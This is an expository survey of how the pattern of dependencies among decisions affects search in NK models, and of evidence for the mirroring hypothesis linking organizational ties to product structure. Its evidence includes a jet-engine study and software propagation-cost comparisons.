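■ - ■ · · ·      ■ - · · · ·      ■ - ■ ■ ■ ■
■ ■ - · · ·      · ■ - · · ·      ■ ■ - · · ·
· · · - ■ ■      ■ ■ ■ - · ·      · · · - · ·
· · · ■ - ■      ■ ■ ■ · - ·      · · · · - ·
· · · ■ ■ -      ■ · ■ ■ ■ -      · · · · · -
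```

In the centralized pattern, a few core decisions affect all the others, and most of the rest affect only themselves. The dependent pattern reverses the direction of influence, so a few decisions depend on all the others and most depend on none. In the hierarchical pattern, higher decisions affect lower ones but never the reverse. The diagonal pattern follows the same rule, but which lower decisions a higher one affects is random. Neither the hierarchical nor the diagonal pattern contains a loop. The block-diagonal pattern consists of separate groups whose members all depend on one another. In the random pattern, every decision depends on the same number of others, chosen by chance.

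The remaining four patterns are less extreme. In the local pattern, each decision depends on its neighbours in a ring, and the small-world pattern moves some of those dependencies elsewhere. The preferential attachment and power law patterns give some decisions much more influence than others. Rivkin and Siggelkow took all ten patterns from published maps of firms, products and networks. These ten are a tiny sample, since 24 dependencies among twelve decisions can form about 280 quadrillion patterns.

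### From three peaks to 129

With 24 dependencies, or an average K of 2, seven of the patterns gave these results:

| Pattern | Local peaks | Searches that reached the best peak | Gain from testing two changes at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | 3.4 | 56.4% | 0.023 |
| Hierarchical | 4.9 | 42.2% | 0.028 |
| Random | 10.7 | 29.4% | 0.032 |
| Local | 14.0 | 24.2% | 0.045 |
| Block-diagonal | 14.9 | 28.9% | 0.057 |
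| Diagonal | 20.1 | 19.8% | 0.039 |
| Dependent | 129.0 | 3.3% | 0.068 |

The peak counts are averages over 200 simulated problems. For the next column, one firm started at each of the 4,096 configurations, changed one decision at a time and kept every change that raised the value of the whole. The last column shows how much more value firms gained when they could also change two decisions at once, as a share of the best possible value. The model had no penalty for testing, so the wider search always did better. These figures come from a draft of the article. The published averages, which Rahmandad (2019) reprints in the appendix to *Interdependence, Complementarity, and Ruggedness of Performance Landscapes*, are slightly different, at 133.3 peaks for the dependent pattern, 16.5 for the block-diagonal one and 11.7 for the random one.

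Within each pattern, more dependencies meant more peaks, but the number of dependencies can be a very poor guide to the number of peaks when comparing different patterns. The dependent pattern had 55.4 peaks with only 12 dependencies, while the centralized pattern had 32.2 peaks with 72 dependencies.

### Influential and dependent decisions

In the centralized pattern with 24 dependencies, two decisions affect all the others, a third affects only those two, and the other nine affect none. Once the first two are set, each of the other ten has one setting that is better however the rest are set, so the searcher's only real difficulty is choosing the first two. These can be set in four ways, each leading to a single best configuration, so there are at most four peaks (Rivkin and Siggelkow give a looser limit of eight).

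In the dependent pattern, nine decisions don't depend on any others, and their contributions alone would form a smooth surface with one peak. But the other two decisions depend on all the rest, so changing any decision redraws both of their contributions. The better setting of an independent decision contributes 0.33 more than the worse one on average, while the redraw changes the total of the two sensitive contributions by an average of 0.47. The redraw therefore often makes an improvement look like a mistake or a mistake look like an improvement. Rivkin and Siggelkow compare this landscape to the dimpled surface of a golf ball.

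A single decision that depends on many others is enough to cause this. Twelve independent decisions have one peak, but if one of them depends on the other eleven, there are 58. If one decision instead affects the other eleven, there are at most two peaks, although the number of marks is the same. *Interactions between dynamic team composition and coordination*, a 2024 simulation paper, summarizes the earlier findings as showing that peaks become fewer when dependencies concentrate on a few decisions, but this is true only if those few decisions influence the others.

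Rivkin and Siggelkow turned this explanation into a rule that a manager could apply by looking at a matrix. They called a decision uninfluential if it affects no other decision, and uninfluenced if it depends on no other. They then generated 450 problems with K = 3, fifty for each of nine patterns, and fitted this equation:

Local peaks = 27.4 − 4.0 × (uninfluential decisions) + 19.8 × (uninfluenced decisions)

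The two counts explained 89.3% of the variance in the number of peaks. Much of that fit probably comes from the dependent pattern, which had 177 peaks, while the other eight had between 6 and 44. The equation predicts about 186 peaks for the dependent pattern, which is close, but minus 5 for the centralized pattern, which had 6. It is more useful for ranking two matrices by number of peaks than for estimating how many either has.

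The rule also relies on the NK model's strong assumption that changing a decision completely redraws every contribution that depends on it. In a real product, a slightly larger engine might need slightly stronger brakes, but most of what made the old brakes good would still apply. Rivkin and Siggelkow suspect that under a milder assumption, one would have to measure how concentrated the influence is as well as count the two extreme kinds of decision.

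This assumption affects some patterns much more than others. With 24 dependencies, the centralized pattern needs 96 random numbers, eight for each decision. The dependent pattern needs 8,218, because each of the two most sensitive decisions needs a separate number for each of the 4,096 configurations. Both matrices have the same number of marks, but marks concentrated in a long row create far more unpredictability than the same number spread over many short rows. The direction of the difference makes sense for real work, but its size, 129 peaks against 3.4, may not carry over.

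### Why modular problems have more peaks than random ones

It seems odd that the block-diagonal pattern has more peaks than the random one, since it is the ideal case of a modular problem. The reason is that peaks in separate blocks multiply. A configuration is a local peak if every block is at one of its own peaks. A fully connected block of n decisions has 2ⁿ/(n + 1) peaks on average, so a block of three has two, and four such blocks have 2⁴ = 16. Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues (2017), in *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes*, treat this as one of the few cases with an exact solution. It agrees well with Rivkin and Siggelkow's simulations:

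| Blocks | Expected peaks | Simulated peaks | Simulated peaks, random pattern with the same K | Tests needed to solve each block alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 2 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 24 |
| 4 of 3 | 16.0 | 14.9 | 10.7 | 32 |
| 3 of 4 | 32.8 | 33.6 | 23.1 | 48 |
| 2 of 6 | 83.6 | 82.9 | 60.8 | 128 |

The random pattern has fewer peaks because its dependencies overlap less. To be a peak, a configuration has to beat all twelve of its neighbours. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, one configuration in 4,096 would be a peak. In a block of three, however, changing any decision replaces the same three contributions. If those contributions are high, all three changes are likely to make things worse, so the chance that a block is at a peak is 1/4, rather than the 1/8 that independent coin tosses would give. In the random pattern, two changes usually have fewer contributions in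 common, so beating one neighbour raises the chance of beating another by less.

But the number of peaks in the whole problem doesn't matter to a team that knows the blocks. The team can solve each block separately, as in the earlier example with three groups of four, and here that takes 32 tests instead of 4,096. The peak count measures how hard a problem is for someone who changes one decision at a time and doesn't use the blocks, not how hard it is for teams whose partition matches them.

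Even without a partition, the peaks of a modular problem are fairly easy to escape. Searches on the block-diagonal pattern reached the best peak almost as often as those on the random pattern, despite the extra peaks. Testing two changes at once also helped more on the block-diagonal pattern than on any other except the dependent one. In a block of three, changing up to two decisions at once lets a searcher reach six of the seven other settings, which reduces the expected number of places to get stuck from 16 to about 1.7.

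The pattern of interactions can greatly affect the number of peaks in large problems, although researchers thought for years that it hardly mattered. Kauffman had compared only the local and random patterns and found almost no difference in how long searches lasted. *Local Optima Networks* (2014) still used only random dependencies because preliminary tests had shown no noticeable difference. With twelve decisions, Rivkin and Siggelkow found 11 to 24% fewer peaks in the random pattern than in the local one. *An analysis of NK and generalized NK landscapes* (2013) also found more peaks when decisions depended on their neighbours. Hwang and colleagues then showed that the number of peaks grows exponentially with the number of decisions, at different rates for the two patterns, even when each decision depends on many others. A modest gap at twelve decisions can therefore become very large in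 a bigger problem.

*Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (2023) reports a conjecture that, when every contribution depends on the same number of decisions, no pattern has more peaks on average than blocks. The diagonal and dependent patterns can exceed the limit of 16 because some of their decisions depend on many others and some on none.

### Real products and two kinds of firm

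The two matrices from real projects were also more rugged than random ones. A car's brake system, with 13 components and a K of 3.8, had an average of 61.2 peaks, compared with 53.0 for random matrices with a K of 4. Kodak's cartridge project, with 14 tasks and a K of 2.5, had an average of 57.6, compared with 53.3 for random matrices with a K of 3. The random matrices had slightly more dependencies, so the comparison understates the difference. One component of the brake system, the size of the front piston, is influential and affects seven of the other twelve. But another component depends on nine others and a third depends on eight, and such sensitive components created many peaks in the simulations.

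The pattern can also change which form of organization does better. Rivkin and Siggelkow gave two managers six of the twelve decisions each. Each period, both managers considered two possible changes. In the decentralized firm, each manager made whichever change was best for their own department. In the other firm, both managers sent their proposals to a chief executive, who chose the combination that was best for the whole firm.

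With K = 2 and random dependencies, the firm with a chief executive finished ahead by 0.007 of the best possible value. With the dependent pattern, the decentralized firm was ahead by 0.032. Rivkin and Siggelkow attribute this to wider exploration, because a chief executive who rejects every temporary loss keeps the firm on the first peak it finds. In the dependent pattern, one department has all the sensitive decisions, while the other department's six decisions depend on nothing. A manager left alone can quickly put those six at their best settings, but a chief executive would block many of these changes because of their side effects on the sensitive decisions. The experiment did not test a firm that divides the sensitive decisions between departments. In every other pattern with K = 2, the two firms differed by at most 0.007, so the pattern rarely gave a strong reason to prefer either.

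### Choices that support one another

A DSM shows that two decisions interact, but not whether they help or hinder each other. Two choices are complements if making one increases the benefit of making the other, as when a broader range of products makes a well-trained sales force more valuable. Rahmandad studied complements with a different model, in which the firm's value is a sum with one term for each choice it has made, each pair of choices made together, each group of three, and so on. Changing one choice leaves many of these terms the same, so similar configurations tend to have similar values.

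This model has far fewer peaks than the NK model, averaging 27 rather than 1,092 with fourteen decisions and every possible interaction. Complementarity reduces the number further, and when all choices were complements, Rahmandad rarely found more than two peaks, however many interactions there were. Two can remain if, for example, having neither of two new practices is worth 0.5, having only one is worth 0.4 and having both is worth 0.8. A firm can then get stuck with neither, because adopting one makes it worse off, but it can't get stuck with only one. When Rahmandad let firms keep random innovations that improved performance, complementarity increased over time and peaks disappeared.

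These results weaken any claim that real firms face hundreds of peaks, but they don't settle whether the dependent pattern is harder than the centralized one. Those two patterns differ only in the direction of their dependencies, and smooth functions like Rahmandad's cannot represent one-way dependencies.

### In what order to decide

Baumann and Siggelkow found in *Dealing with complexity* that when a few decisions affect many others, it makes sense to settle those few early. In their simulations, a team working on part of a design judges changes only by that part's results. When it can find no further improvement, it adds more components, and at the end it judges the whole design.

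With eight fully interdependent components, teams that added one at a time reached 0.876 of the best possible value, compared with 0.860 for teams that considered everything at once. Starting with five components and adding the other three one at a time worked about as well, at 0.875, but starting with three one at a time and then adding the other five together gave only 0.864. Adding components gradually helped because teams at first judged changes only by the components added so far. This let them accept changes that hurt the whole design and so move away from poor peaks. When Baumann and Siggelkow made teams judge every change by the whole design, the advantage disappeared. Teams that never widened their view did far worse than those that considered everything at once.

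Baumann and Siggelkow then arranged 24 dependencies among the eight components in centralized and dependent patterns. Adding influential components first helped because later ones could not disturb them, and adding sensitive components last helped because by then the team knew what those components had to fit. In the reverse order, each new component disrupted earlier work, and teams did worse than if they had considered the whole design from the start. However, teams with fewer than about 18 periods did best by considering the whole design from the start.

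Team New Zealand designed a yacht for the America's Cup in a similar way. It worked on the hull first, with only simple variations of the keel, and ignored the mast and sails until the hull was robust. The case illustrates the method but can't show that another order would have produced a slower boat.

### Who should decide what, and when

Blanco-Fernandez, Leitner and Rausch (2022), in *Dynamic groups in complex task environments*, divided twelve decisions equally among three agents under six of these patterns. In the pattern with three separate blocks of four decisions, each agent has an independent task. A firm whose decisions follow this pattern can give each block to one team, let the teams work at the same time and judge each team by its own results.

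In the centralized pattern, one agent has great influence over the other two. The core decisions should therefore go to one person or a small team, who should compare several possibilities and decide before anyone else starts. The others can then work separately, using the core decisions as design rules. Good choices elsewhere can partly make up for mistakes in the core. In the twelve-decision example, suppose a firm sets the two core decisions at random and then finds the best settings for the other ten. Its average value rises from 0.50 to about 0.65, compared with about 0.72 if it had also chosen the best core. *Choice Interactions and Business Strategy* (2008) uses simulations to study how far later adjustments can make up for strategic mistakes, and finds that this depends on how influential, dependent or autonomous the choices are.

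Hierarchical and diagonal patterns have no loops, so people can decide in sequence without redoing earlier work. If each person picks the setting that is best for their own decision, the firm reaches an average value of 0.67 in one pass. But the person who decides first then ignores the effects on everyone who decides later. Those in charge of early decisions should therefore test how their choices affect later ones, or report to someone who can.

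The dependent pattern requires the opposite division of effort. Blanco-Fernandez and colleagues describe it as a two-stage process, in which agents first do largely independent tasks and then someone combines and finishes the results. The early work is easy to delegate, but the final stage needs the most time and the widest search. Whoever is responsible for that stage should be able to ask for changes to the earlier work, because the settings that were best separately may not work well together.

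When dependencies are random, the work of all three agents remains connected, so no order or simple division removes the need to coordinate. Designers may do better to change the pattern of dependencies. *Managing Complexity Through Selective Decoupling* simulates designers who can suppress or restore interactions between components. It finds that removing harmful interactions can free a search from local peaks, although modularization can also remove useful ones. Rivkin and Siggelkow suggest rearranging dependencies even where their number cannot fall, for example so that a few early decisions constrain many later ones. They add that competitors who can copy the new arrangement will find the search easier too.

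## The mirroring hypothesis and the evidence from firms

The simulations compare firms whose modules do and don't fit the dependencies in their work, but they cannot show how common each kind of firm is. According to the mirroring hypothesis, the modules of real organizations usually fit these dependencies fairly well. People tend to have ties, such as regular communication, a shared location or a common employer, if their tasks depend on each other, and few ties if they don't.

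### Conway's law

The computer scientist Melvin Conway gave an early version of this claim. Conway (1968), in *How Do Committees Invent?*, argued that organizations produce designs that copy their own communication structures, which programmers now call Conway's law. His argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can assign people to the parts of a design without a rough idea of what the parts are. Choosing the teams therefore already settles some of the design.
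2. Some group designed each part of the finished system, though one group may have designed several parts.
3. If two parts work together, the groups that designed them must have agreed on an interface. If the parts have no connection, the groups had nothing to agree on.
4. A diagram of the connected parts therefore has the same shape as a diagram of the groups that negotiated, once all the parts designed by one group are merged into a single point. Mathematicians call this kind of correspondence a homomorphism.
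5. Many different designs could meet the same need. Groups that have no way to communicate cannot agree on an interface, so the organization will end up with a design that doesn't require one.

Conway's examples were anecdotes. In one of them, a research organization assigned five people to write one compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, and three people to write another. The first compiler ran in five phases and the second in three. But the organization had estimated the difficulty of each job before assigning people, so difficulty might explain both the number of people and the number of phases.

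Steps 2 to 4 would also hold if the designers had settled on a design first and then talked to whoever they needed to. Only steps 1 and 5 give the organization any influence over the design, and step 5 depends on how hard it is to open new lines of communication. Conway thought the effect was stronger in large organizations because they are less flexible. He also conceded in a note that step 3 might be trivial, depending on what counts as negotiation.

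An organization can satisfy Conway's condition and still divide its work badly. In the six-task example from the first section, dividing the tasks into {A, B, C} and {D, E, F} leaves two dependencies between teams, while dividing them into {A, B, E} and {C, D, F} leaves six. Conway's diagram is the same for both divisions, two points joined by a line, and it matches the organization as long as the two teams talk. Telling the divisions apart requires comparing the number of dependencies and ties within teams with the number between them.

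### Comparing two matrices

Colfer and Baldwin (2016), in *The mirroring hypothesis*, define mirroring with two matrices. The first is a DSM of the tasks. The second has the same rows and columns, but its diagonal names the person responsible for each task, and a mark elsewhere means that two of these people have a tie. In a mirrored organization, the marks fall in the same cells of both matrices. Suppose Alice does task 1, Bob does task 2 and Carol does task 3, and the only dependency is that task 2 depends on task 1. If the organization is mirrored, Bob has a tie with Alice, and Carol has no ties. When a dependency has no matching tie, nobody may be dealing with it. A tie without a dependency may waste time or indicate a hidden dependency.

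Researchers usually look for a correlation between the two matrices, not a perfect match. The descriptive version of the hypothesis is that ties and dependencies tend to occur in the same places. The normative version is that organizations perform better when the two coincide. Either could be true without the other. For example, firms might mirror their products out of habit even where this hurts performance.

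Neither version specifies which structure shapes the other. Thompson expected organizations to group people by how interdependent their work is, while Conway expected designs to follow the organization. Colfer and Baldwin think people can change both structures, at some cost, and that competition rewards the combinations that deliver the most value for the least cost. *Towards a Reverse Mirroring Hypothesis* adds that firms may choose a product's structure to suit the organization they want. For instance, a firm that wants to buy more parts from suppliers might design a more modular product.

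### Why ties would follow dependencies

Colfer and Baldwin attribute mirroring to the attention it saves. Eight people form 28 pairs, but eighty form 3,160, so the members of a large project cannot all keep up with one another. If they stay in touch mainly with those whose work affects theirs, they hear about most of the problems that concern them and can ignore much of the rest. Nobody has to plan this, because people can start talking where problems keep arising and stop where they don't.

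But some dependencies require no communication. Puranam, Raveendran and Knudsen (2012), in *Organization design*, describe epistemic interdependence, which exists when one person's best choice depends on accurately predicting what another will do. For example, if the power of a car's engine is already fixed, the brake designer can look it up, but if a colleague is still choosing the engine, the brake designer has to predict the choice or ask. Both dependencies get the same mark in a DSM. Colfer and Baldwin apply the hypothesis only to epistemic interdependence, so a test based on a plain DSM may count a missing communication tie as a mismatch even though nobody needed it.

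More communication can make the result worse, even where people need to predict each other's choices. Knudsen and Srikanth (2014), in *Coordinated Exploration*, simulated specialists searching together for a solution, as a structural engineer and an aerodynamics engineer might when designing a windmill blade. Specialists who shared little knowledge couldn't tell whose choice had caused a bad result, so they failed to correct their mistakes. Sharing more knowledge improved their coordination, but they then drew each other into an ever narrower range of designs.

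### A review of 142 studies

Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 empirical studies of mirroring. In 2009 they searched 19 journals and a database of computing research for combinations of terms such as "modularity" and "division of labor". They also followed up references and added studies they already knew. They kept 103 studies that had enough data on both dependencies and ties, and a second search in 2015 added 39. They classed 68 of the 142 studies as descriptive and 74 as normative.

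Eighteen of the descriptive studies cover open collaborative projects, where mirroring is much less common. The other 50 cover firms and industries:

| Subject | Studies | Mirrored | Partly mirrored | Not mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industries | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Work within firms | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Buyers and suppliers | 17 | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Management of knowledge | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
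| Alliances and consortia | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| **All** | **50** | **35 (70%)** | **11 (22%)** | **4 (8%)** |

The 70% is a share of studies, not of firms or dependencies. A study can find a strong correlation even if many individual dependencies have no matching tie. Colfer and Baldwin acknowledge that their classification was subjective, and they counted every study equally. Their search terms also favoured research on modularity, a field whose theory Baldwin had helped to develop.

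The evidence that mirroring improves performance is weaker. The normative studies of firms gave these results:

| Finding | Count | Normative claim |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrored organizations did well | 21 | Supported |
| Unmirrored organizations did badly | 10 | Supported |
| Partly mirrored organizations did well | 20 | Unclear |
| Unmirrored organizations did well | 13 | Contradicted |
| Mirrored organizations did badly | 6 | Contradicted |

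Thirty-one findings support the mirroring hypothesis, 19 contradict it and 20 concern partial mirroring. These counts add up to 70, although Colfer and Baldwin calculate their percentages from a total of 64. Many of the partly mirrored firms divided tasks along the product's modules but kept knowledge of parts they did not make themselves. All 20 findings on partial mirroring were favourable, but Colfer and Baldwin suspect this is because management researchers tend to study successful firms. Nobody knows how many other firms tried partial mirroring and failed.

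In all ten cases where unmirrored organizations did badly, the firms had divided the work into modules before they understood its dependencies. Ford, for example, moved quickly to hand the design and testing of car modules to its suppliers and failed, while Hyundai moved more slowly and appeared to be succeeding. The firms in these studies wrongly believed that their organizations matched their products, because some dependencies were hidden. Cases like these may exaggerate the link between mismatch and failure, because people look harder for missed dependencies after a project fails than after it succeeds.

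### A jet engine

Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles (2004), in *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development*, compared the two matrices for an aircraft engine, Pratt & Whitney's PW4098. The engine had 54 components in eight systems, such as the fan and the combustion chamber. Each component had its own design team, and the company grouped the teams by system. The researchers asked design experts which components depended on which others for their functioning, and asked team members which other teams they had gone to for technical information. Both relations have a direction, so there are 54 × 53 = 2,862 cells to compare:

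| | Interface between components | No interface | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Teams communicated** | 349 | 74 | 423 |
| **Teams did not communicate** | 220 | 2,219 | 2,439 |
| **Total** | 569 | 2,293 | 2,862 |

The matrices agree in 90% of the cells, but about 71% would agree even if the interfaces and the communication were unrelated, because most cells are empty in both matrices. The match is still strong, since teams communicated in 61% of the cells with a known interface and in only 3% of those without one. However, 39% of the known interfaces had no direct communication.

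Some of those interfaces were unimportant. Teams discussed 72% of the strong interfaces, which involved several kinds of dependency or had a large effect on how a component worked, and 53% of the weak ones. Group boundaries also mattered. Teams did not directly discuss 52% of the interfaces between groups, and engineers said in later interviews that many strong interfaces of this kind had seemed weak to them. Within groups, teams often got the information through a third team. The engine was also based on an earlier one, and many interfaces involved spatial arrangements that were not supposed to change, so teams may have seen no need to discuss them.

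The 74 cases of communication without a known interface had different causes. Some teams had found dependencies that the experts had not listed. In one case, a turbine team realized it had to meet a fan team because a planned test of the fan would send high loads through the whole engine. Other teams may have talked because their components affected each other through a third component.

Missing a weak interface usually made the engine perform slightly worse or wear out slightly sooner. But two strong interfaces that teams in different groups had missed caused major setbacks. One led to severe damage in early tests, so the company had to redesign components and rebuild test engines. The other shortened the life of a critical component, and nobody noticed until the first engines were in service, which made it much more expensive to fix. Pratt & Whitney later set up teams to manage such dependencies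 in its next engine. These cases show that a missed interface can cause a major setback, but not that it usually does. Teams did not discuss 70 strong interfaces directly, and Sosa and colleagues describe major setbacks from only two.

Gokpinar, Hopp and Iravani (2010), in *The Impact of Misalignment of Organizational Structure and Product Architecture on Quality*, tested the connection more systematically at a large carmaker. For each vehicle subsystem, they measured how far communication fell short of what the product's structure required, and used warranty repairs to measure quality. Subsystems with a larger shortfall tended to have more quality problems. This is better evidence than a few memorable failures, though something like a new technology may make some subsystems both harder to coordinate and more likely to break.

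### What counts as a tie

The jet-engine results depend on what counts as a tie. Besides the 54 component teams, six teams were responsible for making the engine work as a whole. They took part in 257 of the 680 communications and dealt with almost every other team, so Sosa and colleagues left them out of the comparison. Few interfaces would have lacked a tie if indirect contact through these six teams had counted as one, while counting only membership of the same group would have left every interface between groups without a tie.

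Communication is hard to observe, so researchers often use a shared location or employer as a substitute. These ties usually go together, but not always. Engineers at two firms may talk every day, while two departments of one firm may never talk, so a study of employment can find different ties from a study of communication. In Colfer and Baldwin's review, about three-quarters of the studies within firms and between buyers and suppliers found mirroring, but only two of the six studies of knowledge did. Much of the disagreement between studies may therefore come from differences in what they measure.

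Researchers also have to decide what the organization should mirror. *Organizing for Software Product Development* contrasts teams organized around customers' needs with teams organized around parts of the software, and treats both as forms of mirroring. Under a definition this broad, almost any sensible organization would count as mirroring something.

Later work has not settled the question. Leo (2019), in *Toward a Contingent Model of Mirroring Between Product and Organization*, found that the evidence was still inconsistent and that researchers had not agreed on why. One possible reason is that people differ in how much they know about the interactions between modules. *Product and Organizational Modularity* notes that even modular products can retain some dependencies between modules, which may require elaborate coordination. Grewe (2025), in *A Quantitative Study on Conway's Law in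 Technical Architectures*, reports support for Conway's law, but the study covers computer systems that companies build for themselves rather than physical products.

### What a correlation cannot show

Pratt & Whitney grouped its teams to match the engine's systems, so it is no surprise that communication followed the product. Sosa and colleagues claim only an association. They believe that interfaces mostly led to communication, but allow that communication may also have created some interfaces. For example, two teams that meet often might decide to share a part. Raveendran and colleagues make the related point that, in work generally, many dependencies arise as people do it. A matrix drawn up late in a project may therefore include dependencies that the organization produced.

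The two structures can also match without either having shaped the other. Managers may base both the teams and the components on the same early sketch, or keep both from the previous product. Competition could also produce a correlation if firms with badly matched organizations tend to fail before anyone studies them.

The order of the changes helps rule out some of these explanations. In all seven descriptive studies of industries, the product became more modular first, and the industry then split into more specialized firms, as the computer industry did after IBM's System/360. The new industry structure can hardly have caused the change in the product. But a growing market might have encouraged both, and researchers may have paid less attention to industries that did not split after their products became modular.

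A stronger test would use reorganizations made for reasons unrelated to the product, such as a merger or an office closure. If the dependencies in later versions of the product came to match the new team boundaries more closely, while those in similar products elsewhere did not change in the same way, this would be good evidence that organizations shape what they design.

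## Tests of mirroring in software

For their study of a jet engine, Sosa and colleagues had to ask people about both dependencies and communication. Researchers who study software can get much of this information from records. Programs can extract dependencies from the code, and version control systems record who changed which files and when. Bug trackers, mailing lists and chat logs preserve some of the developers' conversations.

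Very different kinds of organization can also develop similar software. A company may use a small team in one building, while an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and modify, may use hundreds of volunteers in dozens of countries.

### How far a change can spread

MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, compared such products by their propagation cost, the share of a system that a change to a randomly chosen component can reach on average. The calculation has three steps:

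1. Make a DSM of the direct dependencies. In their study the components are source files, and file i depends on file j if it calls a function in j, which means that it uses a piece of code there to do some job.
2. Follow the chains. Multiplying the matrix by itself finds chains of two links, multiplying again finds chains of three, and so on. Add these matrices together, fill in the diagonal because a change to a component always affects that component, and replace every number above zero with 1. The result is the reachability matrix.
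3. Divide the number of filled cells by the total number of cells.

In the reachability matrix of the six-task example, each number below gives the links in the shortest chain from one task to another. An empty cell means that no chain exists:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | | | | | |
| **B** | 1 | 0 | 1 | | | |
| **C** | 2 | 1 | 0 | | | |
| **D** | 1 | | | 0 | | |
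| **E** | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **F** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The diagonal fills six cells, the direct dependencies fill eight and the longer chains fill seven. Together they fill 21 of the 36 cells, so the propagation cost is 58%. If F no longer depended on C, changes in B and C could not reach E or F, so four cells would empty and the propagation cost would fall to 17 of 36, or 47%. Removing D's dependency on A instead would empty only one cell, because changes in A would still reach E and F through B and C. Two systems with the same number of direct dependencies can therefore have quite different propagation costs.

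Propagation cost shows only where a change could spread. In Parnas's index program, the other modules call the line storage module but don't have to change when it stores text differently. The measure counts those calls the same as any others, so it doesn't account for information hiding.

### Five kinds of program

Members of a loosely coupled organization have diverse goals, work in different places and answer to no formal authority. MacCormack and colleagues expected such organizations to make more modular products than tightly coupled ones. They looked for pairs of programs with the same function and similar size, one from each kind of organization.

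Suitable pairs were scarce. Many open-source projects have only one or two developers, so the researchers considered only widely used ones with at least 300 source files. Companies rarely share their code, so for four products they used the first open release of a program that a company had developed privately. Berkeley DB had an open licence from the start, but they counted it as tightly coupled because a handful of people developed it together. These are the results:

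| Program | Loosely coupled | Contributors | Propagation cost | Tightly coupled | Propagation cost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash | 138 | 7.7% | MyBooks | 47.1% | 6.1 |
| Word processor | AbiWord | 160 | 8.3% | StarWriter | 41.8% | 5.1 |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric | 19 | 23.6% | StarCalc | 54.3% | 2.3 |
| Operating system | Linux 2.6.8 | 515 | 7.2% | Solaris | 22.6% | 3.1 |
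| Operating system | Linux 2.1.32 | 228 | 7.2% | XNU | 24.8% | 3.4 |
| Database | MySQL | 60 | 11.3% | Berkeley DB | 43.2% | 3.8 |

The loosely coupled organization had the more modular product in every comparison. A change to one file could affect about 2,700 files on average in Solaris, compared with about 480 in Linux. Because Solaris had almost twice as many files, the researchers also compared XNU, the core of Apple's operating system, with an older version of Linux of similar size.

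MacCormack and colleagues described the differences as up to a factor of eight in a working paper, but gave a factor of six in the abstract of the published article. The lower figure matches the largest gap within a pair. A factor of nearly eight appears only if one compares different kinds of program, such as StarCalc and Linux.

The number of direct dependencies does not explain these gaps. Gnumeric has a higher density of direct dependencies than StarCalc (1.6% of cells against 1.4%) but less than half the propagation cost.

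For each pair, the researchers also tested whether the files in one program could reach, or be reached from, a larger share of the system than the files in the other. All twelve tests gave p-values below 0.01. But files in the same program are not independent observations, since a single link can change the reach of hundreds of them. A reliable difference between two programs is also weak evidence about two kinds of organization, because the sample for that question is only five kinds of program. If neither kind of organization tended to produce more modular code, the open project's code would still be more modular in all five comparisons with a probability of 1 in 32. That figure treats the comparisons as independent, but StarWriter and StarCalc came from the same company's office suite. Counting them as one case raises the probability to 1 in 16.

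### What else could explain the gap

MacCormack and colleagues suggest two ways the organization could have caused the difference. Developers who share an office can easily learn how a colleague's code works and use it directly, which gradually makes the modules more dependent on each other. Alternatively, the designers may have chosen the structure to suit the organization's needs. A company may care most about speed and features, while an open project needs code that a newcomer can modify without understanding all of it. In the second case, the organization would shape the product whether or not its communication patterns had any direct effect.

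Selection could produce the same result without anyone adapting a design. Volunteers can choose among many young projects and may join the ones whose code is easiest to work on. Projects with tangled code would then stay small, and the study would have missed them because it left out small projects.

Gnumeric shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. Its propagation cost was the highest of the open projects, and its team was unusually concentrated. One person made almost 40% of the changes, and the top four made about 70%. In the Apache web server, whose propagation cost was below 1%, the top four made less than 25%. MacCormack and colleagues count this as further support for mirroring, but they looked into Gnumeric's team only after seeing its result. They also acknowledge that its tightly connected code may have driven away contributors, whose number fell from over 50 to between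 10 and 15. Spreadsheets may also need more connections than other programs. StarCalc, another spreadsheet, had the highest propagation cost of the tightly coupled products.

The programs' age and function may also matter. The researchers analysed an early-1990s version of MyBooks, while GnuCash began in 1997, when its developers could learn from earlier finance programs. Linux and Solaris are a better comparison in this respect because they date from about the same time and both drew on Unix. The researchers matched programs by type and size but did not check that they had the same features.

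Differences in how programmers divide code into files could also exaggerate the gap. In the finance, word processor and database pairs, the tightly coupled product had about two and a half times as many lines per file, and a longer file can contain more calls to other files. These pairs also have the three largest ratios in the table. In the other three pairs, the files were similar in length but the ratios were still between 2.3 and 3.4, so file length cannot account for the whole gap.

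The study's main limitation as a test of mirroring is that it didn't measure ties, so the results don't show whether the people who worked on connected files talked to each other. The two kinds of organization also differ in goals, membership, authority and location, and five pairs are too few to separate their effects.

### Measuring ties directly

Cataldo, Wagstrom and colleagues (2006) measured socio-technical congruence, the share of coordination needs that have a matching tie, and found that development took less time when congruence was higher. *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures* (Cataldo and Herbsleb, 2013) extended the work to software failures and a second company.

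They find the coordination needs by multiplying three matrices:

CR = TA × TD × TAᵀ

TA has a row for each developer and a column for each file, and shows who changed what. TD shows which files depend on each other, and TAᵀ is TA with its rows and columns swapped. The result, CR, has a row and a column for each developer. Two people need to coordinate if one changed a file that depends on a file the other changed. Congruence is then

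(pairs who need to coordinate and have a tie) / (pairs who need to coordinate)

Suppose six people each do one task in the six-task example. Six pairs need to coordinate: A and B, B and C, A and D, D and E, E and F, and C and F. If people have ties only within their own team, the partition {A, B, C}, {D, E, F} covers four of the six pairs, a congruence of 67%. The partition {A, B, E}, {C, D, F} covers two, or 33%. Putting everyone in one team gives 100%, because the measure does not penalize unnecessary ties. It therefore tests only whether people have ties where their work is interdependent, which is half of the mirroring hypothesis.

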